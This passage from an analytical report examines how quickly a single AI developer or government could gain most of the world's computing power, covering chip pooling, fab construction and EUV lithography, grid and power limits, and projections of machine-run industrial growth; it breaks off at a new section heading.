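The legal obstacles are larger. The Defense Production Act no longer includes a general power to requisition property, and some of the companies' data centers are in other countries. The government could rent the compute instead. At the price Google pays SpaceX, half of the 16 million H100-equivalents would cost about $315 billion a year. The United States could afford that, but such a large buyer would drive up prices, and existing tenants would have to agree to leave.

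China could not get a majority by pooling its companies' chips. Those companies hold just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about a million H100-equivalents, which is less than Anthropic alone was using. Smuggled chips and compute rented abroad would add to this, but a Chinese project could not count on keeping the rented compute. Domestic production will not make up the difference soon, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

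An American project that pooled existing chips would no longer have to bargain with the domestic companies that rent out computing power. Its foreign rivals would have far less computing power to use in catching up. But the project would still need new chips to expand, and most of them would come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

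## How long one actor would need to make leading-edge chips

A developer that wanted new chips without buying them from TSMC would have to design them, run a fab to make them, and perhaps build the fab's machines. The leading AI developers have done only the design work. Google has designed its own AI processors for more than a decade and OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom, but both pay other companies to manufacture them. Huawei comes closest to doing all three, since it trains AI models, designs chips, works with SMIC to produce them, and reportedly helps coordinate China's attempt to build an EUV machine. But its models are not among the world's best, and it has the Chinese state's support.

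A good team can usually design a chip in two or three years. Starting a fab takes longer, and developing the machines it uses has taken decades.

### From an empty site to finished chips

Leading-edge factories for logic chips, which do calculations, can take three or more years to build in the United States (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). Builders first build a cleanroom with filtered air and floors that barely vibrate. Engineers then install hundreds of machines, connect them to gases, water and power, and tune each one.

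A smaller plant, the research fab of SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab chip complex in Texas, broke ground near Austin in April 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the building to take 15 months and the equipment another six, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*.

The fab also needs a process, the recipe for turning a blank wafer into chips. A leading-edge process has more than a thousand steps that add material, print patterns, etch material away, and clean and measure the wafer. Chipmakers spend years developing a process, then more years reducing the defects it causes.

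Memory and packaging need their own plants and processes. The Chinese memory maker CXMT started in 2016 and was still working toward mass production of high-bandwidth memory ten years later.

| Part of the task | Example | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and equip a research fab | Terafab, Austin | About 21 months, expected | About $3 billion |
| Build a full-size logic fab and start production | TSMC's first fab in Arizona | About 3.5 years | $12 billion in the original plan |
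| Bring a licensed process into production | Rapidus, Japan | Five years or more | About 5 trillion yen, including the fab |
| Build a memory fab | Micron, Idaho | Almost 4 years, planned | About $15 billion in the original plan |
| Build an advanced packaging plant | Amkor, Arizona | Over 2 years, planned | $7 billion for two phases |
| Develop EUV machines | ASML | 13 years from first machines to commercial use | More than €6 billion |

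The cost of Terafab's research fab comes from a website that tracks the project. A company with enough money could do several of these steps at once, so the total time could be shorter than the sum of the steps. But it cannot start reducing defects in its own fab until the machines are running.

### Why yield takes so long

If defects land at random and any defect ruins a chip, the yield of working chips is

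yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

An AI processor can cover about 8 square centimeters, and roughly 65 chips of that size fit on a standard wafer. The table compares it with a phone-sized chip of 1 square centimeter:

| Defects per square centimeter | Yield of small chips | Yield of AI processors | Working AI processors per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.03% | One in every 46 wafers |
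| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 44 |

A fab with half a defect per square centimeter could run a decent business making small chips but would get only about one working AI processor from each wafer. If a wafer cost $20,000 to process, that processor would cost nearly $17,000 before memory and packaging. With a tenth of a defect per square centimeter, each would cost about $690. Designers include spare circuits and switch off broken ones, so real yields are higher than the formula predicts. Large chips still need a much cleaner process than small ones, and a new fab may produce working chips long before it can supply an AI developer.

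A single fab with good yield could make a very large difference to a developer. If it processed 20,000 wafers a month and got 29 working processors from each, it would make about 7 million processors a year, each roughly the size of an H100. All the AI chips running at the end of 2025 were equivalent to between 12 and 16 million H100s. If each wafer needed 20 EUV passes, and each EUV machine handled 100 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, the fab would need seven machines, about a tenth of what ASML can make in 2026.

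### The EUV machine

Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, print with 193-nanometer light through a thin layer of water. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so it can print much finer patterns, but it is very hard to make and control.

Inside the machine, a generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. A laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum and reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten mirrors. The light reflects off a mask, which is also a mirror, and other mirrors shrink the mask's pattern onto a wafer that moves underneath with nanometer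 precision.

Trumpf's laser and Zeiss's mirrors are among the more than 100,000 components in each machine, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). A fab also needs blank masks, light-sensitive chemicals and mask inspection equipment made for EUV, most of which come from Japan.

Researchers had been working on EUV since the 1980s. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers only began commercial production with them in 2019. For years the main obstacle was the light source, because a dim source needs more time to print each wafer and a slow machine costs too much to run. Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML in 2012 and helped pay for the research, and the machines became reliable only after years of testing in those companies' fabs.

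ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and has capacity for about 65 in 2026. A standard machine travels in about 40 freight containers, and engineers then spend months reassembling it in the fab.

### TSMC in Arizona

Four current projects show what happens when the organization building the fab starts with different advantages.

| | TSMC in Arizona | Rapidus | China's EUV program | Terafab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
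| Starts with | Its own working process | A process from IBM | A prototype with salvaged parts | A process from Intel |
| Earlier target | Production in 2024 | All chip types by March 2028 | Working chips by 2028 | Small batches by early 2027 |
| Result or latest plan | Production in late 2024 | Standard chips by March 2028, AI chips later | 2030, according to insiders | Test chip in mid-2027, volume in late 2028 |
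| Money | $165 billion planned for the whole site | 2.6 trillion yen from the government | Not public | $16.8 billion for the first phase |
| Main purchases from outside | Machines, materials | Process, machines | Second-hand parts | Process, machines |

TSMC had the easiest task because it already made the same kind of chip in Taiwan. It announced its Arizona fab in May 2020, started construction in April 2021 and planned to begin production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025, saying it could not find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan, but a new entrant would have no experienced workforce elsewhere to draw on. The fab started volume production in late 2024, with yields close to those in Taiwan.

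TSMC's Arizona plan has grown from $12 billion for one fab to $165 billion for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. Even TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker, took about four and a half years to get from announcement to production there. When Nvidia showed its first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months from the start of construction to production, compared with about 42 for its fab in Arizona. The comparison is imperfect because the Kumamoto fab makes older types of chips without EUV, but local labor and building practices do affect how long a fab takes.

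### Rapidus

Rapidus, a Japanese company, started in 2022 with almost no manufacturing experience. It bought its 2-nanometer process from IBM, which develops chip technology but no longer makes chips for sale. The Japanese government has provided 2.6 trillion yen (about $16 billion), according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026).

Rapidus moved quickly at first. It began construction in Hokkaido in September 2023, started its pilot line in April 2025 and soon had working transistors. But transistors have to work together in huge numbers. Chipmakers often test this by making static random-access memory (SRAM), a simple circuit repeated many times, which makes faults easy to find. In November 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov) reported that the company was having trouble with this step. Rapidus replied that its research was confidential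 and that it still expected to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026).

Three weeks later the plan changed. Rapidus will start with standard chips for products such as cars and robots, and chips for AI data centers will follow in the fiscal year that begins in April 2028, or later, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026). The company has not finished the more complex design kit for AI chips. Customers cannot complete their designs without this kit, which tells them what a process can make and how its circuits will behave.

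As of July 2026, Rapidus also had no customer committed to buying in volume (James 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). An AI developer with its own fab would not need one, because it could use the chips itself, but it would have every other problem Rapidus has had. Rapidus is adding advanced packaging next to its fab, but it still buys its lithography machines from ASML and does not make high-bandwidth memory.

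### China's tool program

Unlike the other three projects, China has to make the chipmaking machines as well as the chips, because export controls have kept ASML's EUV machines out of the country since 2019.

China finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, using parts from older ASML equipment and, reportedly, help from former ASML engineers. The machine produced EUV light but no working chips, according to Reuters reporting from that December summarized by TrendForce (2025). The official goal was working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Copying Zeiss's mirrors remained one of the biggest obstacles, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. The prototype still had not made any chips by August 2026.

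The Shanghai startup Langdao Silex has since shown a separate EUV light source. It claims that 90 percent of the components are Chinese and promises to commercialize the light source within three to five years. The light source's reported performance is far below what commercial production needs. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. They suspected that such announcements were partly meant to attract funding and to persuade other governments that export controls do not work.

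Low and colleagues use ASML's history to forecast China's progress in lithography. Their starting estimates are the late 2030s for large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometer chips. A simple version of their method gives a similar date for EUV. ASML took 13 years to get from its first machines to commercial production, and 13 years from China's prototype would be 2038. China might be faster because it knows which approach worked and can hire people who worked on it, but it lacks the suppliers that ASML had.

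About five weeks after this forecast, news reports suggested that its DUV part was too slow. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), summarizing reporting in The Information, says a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, with the first due at three Chinese chipmakers in 2026. The reports do not contradict the forecast outright, since it concerned large-scale use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the Chinese target at five machines a year, compared with about 130 from ASML. At that rate, replacing the roughly 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024 would take 36 years. Production will presumably grow, and China is much stronger in machines that etch and deposit materials. Still, the first deliveries are a reason to move the DUV forecast earlier. They are weaker evidence about EUV, where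 the optics and light source are far more difficult.

China's experience is probably the best guide to how long an AI developer would need to make leading-edge chips if every toolmaker refused to sell to it. China has had years of state funding, a large domestic chip industry and a strong motive, and it still cannot make chips with EUV lithography.

### Terafab

Terafab is the first attempt by the owner of a major AI developer, SpaceXAI, to make its own leading-edge chips. Elon Musk announced the project in March 2026. In August, SpaceX and Tesla presented plans for a main site in Grimes County, Texas. They intend to make, package and test logic and memory chips there, work that is normally spread across several countries. They plan to spend $16.8 billion on the first phase, which is to employ about 3,000 people.

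The project aims eventually to produce enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that this would cost $5 trillion to $13 trillion, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. The first phase would pay for at most a third of a percent of that. The companies think total investment at the site could reach $119 billion.

Terafab's schedule is already slipping. In August, Peddie's *Tesla SpaceX bet big on Terafab* described a plan to make small batches of a Tesla chip at the research fab in late 2026 or early 2027. By October, Musk hoped for a working SRAM test chip there in May or June 2027 and volume production at the main site in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called these dates "insanely fast" and was not sure Terafab would meet them. If SemiAnalysis is right about construction, the research fab won't be ready to process wafers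 until about January 2028, more than six months after Musk's date for the test chip.

Terafab also depends heavily on the existing industry. It licenses Intel's 14A process, and its foundry manager spent 18 years at Intel. Its managers have reportedly ordered machines from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. The project will start with ASML's machines, although Musk has promoted a different kind of EUV light source. TSMC will not license its technology but may help build and maintain the plant in exchange for space in it, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). SpaceX is still planning a training cluster with 440,000 Nvidia processors.

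Licensing from Intel is also risky because 14A is not yet in production. Intel had told investors that it might pause or abandon 14A if it could not find a large outside customer, according to Borecraft's *Intel's post-18A roadmap hangs on landing 14A foundry customers*. It has also pushed back completion of its Ohio fab from 2025 to about 2030. Terafab is therefore trying to start a fab faster than experienced chipmakers usually do, with a process that nobody has used at scale.

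Musk thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up their deliveries. A rich buyer can evidently get its orders sooner, though another buyer may then wait longer.

### Which delays AI could shorten

AI could do much of the design work. Finishing Rapidus's design kit, for example, involves circuit design, modeling and documentation, which resemble the coding and optimization tasks that AI models already do as well as skilled people. AI could also search for better process settings, compare faults across thousands of wafers and suggest what caused them. These are large parts of the job, and Terafab and Rapidus would both gain a lot if AI did them well.

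Testing an answer takes longer, because someone has to make the wafer. A leading-edge wafer usually takes about four months to go through all its steps. Eight full rounds of correction would take 32 months if the fab had to see the results of each before starting the next. An AI that chose its experiments well enough to finish in four rounds would save 16 months. The best model in TasteVal achieved a similar reduction in computing experiments, but nobody has shown that AI can reduce physical experiments as much, and chipmakers keep most of the relevant data secret.

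Fabs start new wafers every day, try many settings at once and test short sequences of steps in a few days, so they do not work strictly in rounds. Rapidus also plans to process wafers one at a time instead of in batches, which it hopes will cut the full cycle to about 50 days. Eight rounds would then take 13 months. Single-wafer processing may lower the fab's output, but a developer in a hurry might accept that.

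Construction and equipment are harder to speed up with software. AI could plan the building work and help unskilled crews, but concrete still has to set, and installing machines takes practical knowledge that people rarely write down. AI might get more wafers out of each EUV machine, but it could not quickly increase the number of machines, because Zeiss would first need more equipment and time to polish their mirrors.

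These figures give a rough minimum of two years from breaking ground to the first chips. Even if AI solved every design and process problem in advance and the first wafers worked, a project would need about 21 months to build and equip a research fab and four months to make the wafers, assuming toolmakers delivered on time. Four rounds of correction would bring the total to about three and a half years. Faster building methods could shorten both estimates, and a full-size fab would probably take longer.

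Kokotajlo's bet that a superintelligent AI could build its own EUV machines in less than six months looks very optimistic compared with these times. SemiAnalysis expects Tesla to need six months just to install equipment that other companies have already made. The bet is more plausible if the AI also has many capable robots and workshops, or finds a way to print chips with much simpler machines. None of the four projects appears to have reported a measured reduction in its schedule from using AI.

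A developer could avoid most of the wait by taking over a company that already has fabs. Contrary Research's *Building an American TSMC* compares starting from scratch, borrowing TSMC's expertise and relying on an existing American chipmaker, and concludes that the United States has no realistic route without Intel. The same logic applies to an AI developer with enough money, if governments allow the purchase. The developer would get buildings, machines, a process and thousands of people who know how to run them, but it would still depend on ASML for new machines and servicing.

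## Electricity and the grid as limits on one project

A developer can't use its chips without data centers that have enough electricity to run them. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (billion watts) at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its flagship site in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at full load, about as much as 313,000 American family homes, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

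### How a data center gets its power

Electricity usually reaches a large data center over high-voltage transmission lines. Big transformers in a substation lower the voltage, and smaller ones lower it again before the current reaches the servers. If the supply fails, batteries take over until diesel generators start. AI sites also need batteries in normal operation, because their servers' load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Many owners sign long-term contracts with particular power plants. These contracts fix a price and can help finance a new plant, but they do not provide a grid connection for the data center.

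To connect a data center to the grid, the owner applies to the utility or grid operator, whose engineers simulate the network at peak demand with the new load added. If the load would strain any line or transformer, the engineers estimate the cost of upgrades. The utility starts building them if the applicant decides to go ahead.

New power plants go through a similar process, and their waits are better documented. According to Works in Progress, the median American plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. In October 2025, data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were in a separate queue to join the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts.

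Most of those data centers will probably never be built. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests they have filed in the United States since 2000. Some file the same project in several places to see where it can connect most cheaply. Grid operators generally handle requests in order of arrival, so a speculative project can delay a serious one. When a project drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for may never be built, and the operator may have to redo its studies of later projects.

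Power equipment is also scarce. American electricity use hardly grew between 2005 and 2023, which gave manufacturers little reason to expand. *The IEA Weighs in*, by the newsletter writer currentclimatedp, reports that transformers now take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five. Manufacturers are enlarging existing factories but building few new ones, because they fear having too much capacity later.

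Some of the wait is avoidable. Grids are built to meet peak demand that lasts only a few hours a year, and an operator that agreed to switch off its data center during those hours might not have to wait for every upgrade. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting in queues to connect, including power plants and batteries as well as data centers. It estimates that flexible connections and better grid technology could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect soon. An AI developer could accept such terms more easily than most businesses because a training run can stop and resume. If it switched off for 100 hours a year, it would lose about 1 percent of its computing time.

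### What tripling every year would mean

OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. The table continues that trend and compares it with forecasts.

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity if it keeps tripling | Forecast for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.7 gigawatts | 5 to 6 gigawatts, by outside forecasters |
| 2027 | 17 gigawatts | "Low double-digit" gigawatts, by OpenAI itself |
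| 2028 | 51 gigawatts | At least 50 gigawatts for the whole US AI sector, by Anthropic in 2025 |

OpenAI's forecast is below the trend. Epoch AI interprets it as perhaps 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, which would mean growth of about 2.5 times a year. Another year at that rate would bring the total to 30 gigawatts at the end of 2028.

The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. On the tripling trend, OpenAI alone would have nearly that much capacity three years later. This comparison slightly overstates OpenAI's electricity use, because a data center rarely draws its full capacity.

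The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centers will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is an average of 114 gigawatts. If demand grew at a steady rate until then, it would average about 85 gigawatts in 2028, and a company with 51 gigawatts running at three quarters of capacity would account for 45 percent of it. The outlook also counts 93 large AI sites with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. OpenAI would need the capacity of all 93 sites. That capacity is about equal to Britain's peak demand, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026).

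But a project could lead the world in compute with much less power. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, half of the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would have needed about 9 gigawatts, less than OpenAI hopes to have in 2027. A developer that rents existing data centers also gets their grid connections without joining a queue, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

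### Ways around the grid

A developer that needs new sites can try to power them itself. The costs below are rough estimates for one gigawatt of steady supply, based on typical prices around 2025, and exclude fuel.

| Source of power | Time until it runs | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines on site | Months if turbines are available, about five years for a newly ordered large one | $3 billion to $4 billion |
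| Solar panels and batteries | One to two years | About $8 billion |
| Restarted nuclear reactor | About three years | About $2 billion |
| New large nuclear reactors | Ten years or more | About $16 billion |
| Solar panels in orbit | Unknown | About $15 billion for the launches alone |

On-site gas generation has the best record for speed. When xAI opened Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress. Those turbines were meant to become backup once the utility upgraded the grid connection. For Colossus 2, the company put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different environmental regulator.

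On-site gas generation worked for one site but may not work for dozens. The IEA calculates that a site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, because turbines need maintenance and sometimes fail. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency, Kauf (2026) put the American pipeline of on-site gas projects for data centers at 47 gigawatts. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the projects had started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Because some of that capacity would be needed as backup, it would reliably supply perhaps 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand, shared among all developers.

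Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas would deliver power sooner than the grid at large scale. GE Vernova told investors in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, or about four years of work at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach. Buyers have started turning to other suppliers. Boom Supersonic, which had set out to build airliners, received an order that same month for 1.2 gigawatts of small turbines from the data center developer Crusoe.

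A project that waits for grid power still faces the turbine shortage, because utilities need turbines too. The IEA projects that natural gas will supply around 60 percent of the electricity for large American data centers by 2030, according to TechCentral.ie's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026).

Solar panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so supplying a steady gigawatt takes at least 4 gigawatts of panels, or about 5 after losses. The panels would cover about 125 square kilometers. The project would also need around 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through a night and some gas generators for cloudy weeks. This is about as much solar as the Texas grid has been adding each year. Its highest solar output rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 gigawatts in September 2025, a little over 5 gigawatts a year.

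At that rate, Texas's solar growth would take nearly half a century to supply 51 gigawatts. China installed more than enough panels to supply that much in 2024 alone, so the world can make the equipment. An American project would need the land and probably a lot of Chinese batteries.

Existing reactors are the quickest source of nuclear power, but a developer that contracts for their output takes it away from other customers. Restarting a closed reactor adds supply, but few are in good enough condition. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its owner plans to reopen the reactor in 2027 with a capacity of about 0.8 gigawatts. The two newest large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, provide 2.2 gigawatts but took more than ten years to build and cost about $35 billion. Developers of smaller reactors expect their first American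 plants around 2030, too late for a project that wants to triple its capacity before then.

**Moving abroad.** China has the most spare power. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology who toured the country's AI sites in 2025, found that people there considered energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). However, US export controls keep an American developer from taking its best chips there. The Persian Gulf states have gas, sunlight and money, and OpenAI's partners are building a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. But the IEA notes that data centers have come under attack in conflict zones, and that the conflict in the Middle East could affect where companies build. The host government would also gain leverage over the project.

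Data centers in orbit are unlikely to matter to a project this decade. Solar panels in the right orbit get almost constant sunlight, and they face no local opposition. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. If a complete system weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is an optimistic guess, one gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $15 billion to launch at $1,500 per kilogram. Google has suggested that launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would reduce that to $2 billion. Satellites also have to radiate all their heat away, and technicians cannot easily replace a failed chip.

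### Whether money can solve the problem

Electricity is a small part of what AI costs. Running the Abilene site at full load for a year would take about 10.5 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $840 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site costs well over $40 billion, and spreading $40 billion over five years gives $8 billion a year. Power is then less than a tenth of the annual total, and tripling its price would raise that total by about 19 percent.

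Delay is far more expensive. One gigawatt supports about 900,000 H100-equivalents. If they rent for $1.50 an hour each, the owner loses about $12 billion for every year they sit idle. The owner should therefore be willing to pay for solar panels and batteries, for someone else's turbines at several times the normal price, or for a new transmission line. On this reading, the power shortage mostly makes AI a bit more expensive.

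The opposing view is that the equipment doesn't exist yet and no amount of money will produce it in time. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. The IEA's projections partly support this. The five largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about 75 percent more in 2026, but the agency left its central forecast for 2030 almost unchanged from a year earlier because bottlenecks had tightened along the whole supply chain. Some of those bottlenecks are in memory and packaging, so power doesn't account for all of the agency's caution.

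Recent growth supports the optimists. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the largest AI sites more than tripled in 18 months despite the queues for grid connections, though from a small base. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew 50 percent in 2025 while OpenAI's capacity tripled, so OpenAI grew largely by taking a bigger share of the total.

That suggests a way to reconcile the two views. For the next few years, high prices will mainly affect who gets the turbines and transformers, and only later lead to more factories. A rich project can therefore get what it needs by outbidding other buyers if it needs a modest share of the supply, but not if it needs most of it, because it would run out of buyers to outbid.

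### Local opposition

Local voters can restrict data centers even when developers have ample money. On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

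The complaint that data centers raise electricity bills has some basis. In the grid region between Chicago and New Jersey, what suppliers pay each year to secure enough generating capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025, although delays in connecting new power plants also contributed. The IEA finds that data centers need not raise prices where a grid has spare capacity, because they spread its fixed costs over more sales.

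A local measure can stop construction in one town or county, but it generally does not close a data center that is already running, and a developer can move to a more welcoming place nearby. A statewide ban would be much harder to avoid. Governments have wider powers over permits, but those are also mostly local. Local measures would matter more if they spread, because developers like to build near cities. According to Kauf, 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States in June were within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. Opposition can also stop a transmission line that has to cross several counties, even if the county with the data center wants it.

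### Size, speed or choice of site

For a project that wants up to about 10 gigawatts in the next two years, power mainly limits where it can build. The project can rent sites that are already connected to the grid, look for places with spare grid capacity, and pay extra for turbines. About 10 gigawatts would be enough to run a very large share of the compute that exists today.

Power also limits how fast a project can grow. If OpenAI could only double its capacity each year instead of tripling it, it would have about 15 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and would reach 51 gigawatts in the autumn of 2030, almost two years later than if it had tripled. Better chips would make up some of the difference. Each gigawatt of OpenAI's capacity supported about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 900,000 in 2025, a gain of about a third per year. A project whose power supply stopped growing could still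 add compute at around that rate by replacing old chips, if its chip suppliers kept delivering.

The evidence shows no fixed limit on a project's size. The sun, gas fields and uranium could supply far more than 51 gigawatts, and China's solar industry shows how quickly a country can add power when it has the factories. To grow much faster than the world's power industry, a project would first have to speed up that industry's growth, which takes more factories, electricians and land. A software explosion on chips that are already running would need no new grid connection, so connection queues would not slow it down.

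## How fast a machine-run industry could replace outside suppliers

A project that could use AI-run machines to build its own power plants, fabs and robots would not have to wait for other companies to expand. How soon it could stop relying on those companies depends on how fast the machines multiply and on what the project must own before the machines start.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages:

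| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labor | People following an AI's instructions | A single tenfold rise in output |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines, including those that make robots | Doubling about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Tiny machines that build almost anything | Doubling in days or weeks |

Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start later and run more slowly than a software explosion. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model at once, but making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

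The tenfold figure for the first stage comes from multiplying three guesses. AI coaching might double what a manual worker produces, better planning might triple what a firm produces, and office workers who lose their jobs might double the manual workforce. The guess about planning looks high. According to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a plant near the top of its industry gets only about 50 percent more from its inputs than the average plant, and AI could probably close about a third of that gap. If that smaller gain replaced the tripling, output would rise less than fivefold.

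For the second stage, Forethought compares the $2.6 trillion of value that US manufacturing added in 2022 with the $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings it used. At that ratio, capital produces about half its own value each year and takes about two years to double, though cheap AI labor might cut that to one year or less. An appendix to the same note instead gives "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

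The estimate for nanotechnology is based on biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it is evidently physically possible for complicated things to multiply that fast. These examples are not evidence about when anyone could build machines that do the same.

Forethought also expects robots to get cheaper with experience, so that their growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. Going from one doubling a year to one a month would then take two to nine years. Davidson assumes the monthly pace from the start in his most plausible route for a single company.

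### What an input–output table can show

Binder has a firmer basis for the second stage in input–output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. For example, the entry for aluminum shows how much electricity, ore and machining goes into a dollar's worth of metal. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

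Binder took the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and replaced the human workers with robots and computing power. He then applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest growth an economy can sustain. Each industry has to produce enough to supply what the others use up, replace worn-out equipment and equip new capacity. One mix of industries lets them all grow together at the highest possible rate.

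In a simple model, an economy makes only machines and electricity. It has 100 machines in factories, which make 100 new machines a year, and 100 in power plants, which supply exactly the electricity the factories need. Robots do all the work and nothing wears out. After a year the economy has 300 machines. If it puts half in factories and half in power plants, it can make 150 more the next year. It therefore grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. No other split does better for long, because the extra machines would sit idle, either without electricity or without factories to supply.

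Suppose an economy starts with 20 machines in factories and 180 in power plants, and households give up most of their electricity. It makes only 20 machines in the first year and takes about 3.4 years to double. After that it grows as fast as the balanced economy. The United States is in a similar position because machinery makes up 1.1 percent of its output today, compared with 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix, according to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

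Binder's essay and series give these results:

| Case | Time to double |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, 2017 methods | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Robots and computing ten times as expensive | About 2 years |
| Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | About 4 years, then 2 more |
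| Production redesigned for cheap machine labor | 4 to 8 months |

In Binder's own series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if equipment is used as it is today. This contradicts his claim in the essay that such an increase would not slow growth significantly. Still, a doubling time of 2.1 years is far shorter than the 30 years that national economies have recently taken.

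The economists Jones and Tonetti expect much slower growth. In their preliminary model, automation raises output by only 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060, because the tasks that people still do limit overall output. They used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks become automated, and they call that estimate the weakest part of their results. Binder answers that if people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it until production had grown 20-fold. That is convincing for ordinary jobs, but not for specialized work such as polishing mirrors for Zeiss, because the freed workers would lack the skills.

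The main disagreement is about whether full automation will happen, which Binder assumes. Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

### One company instead of a country

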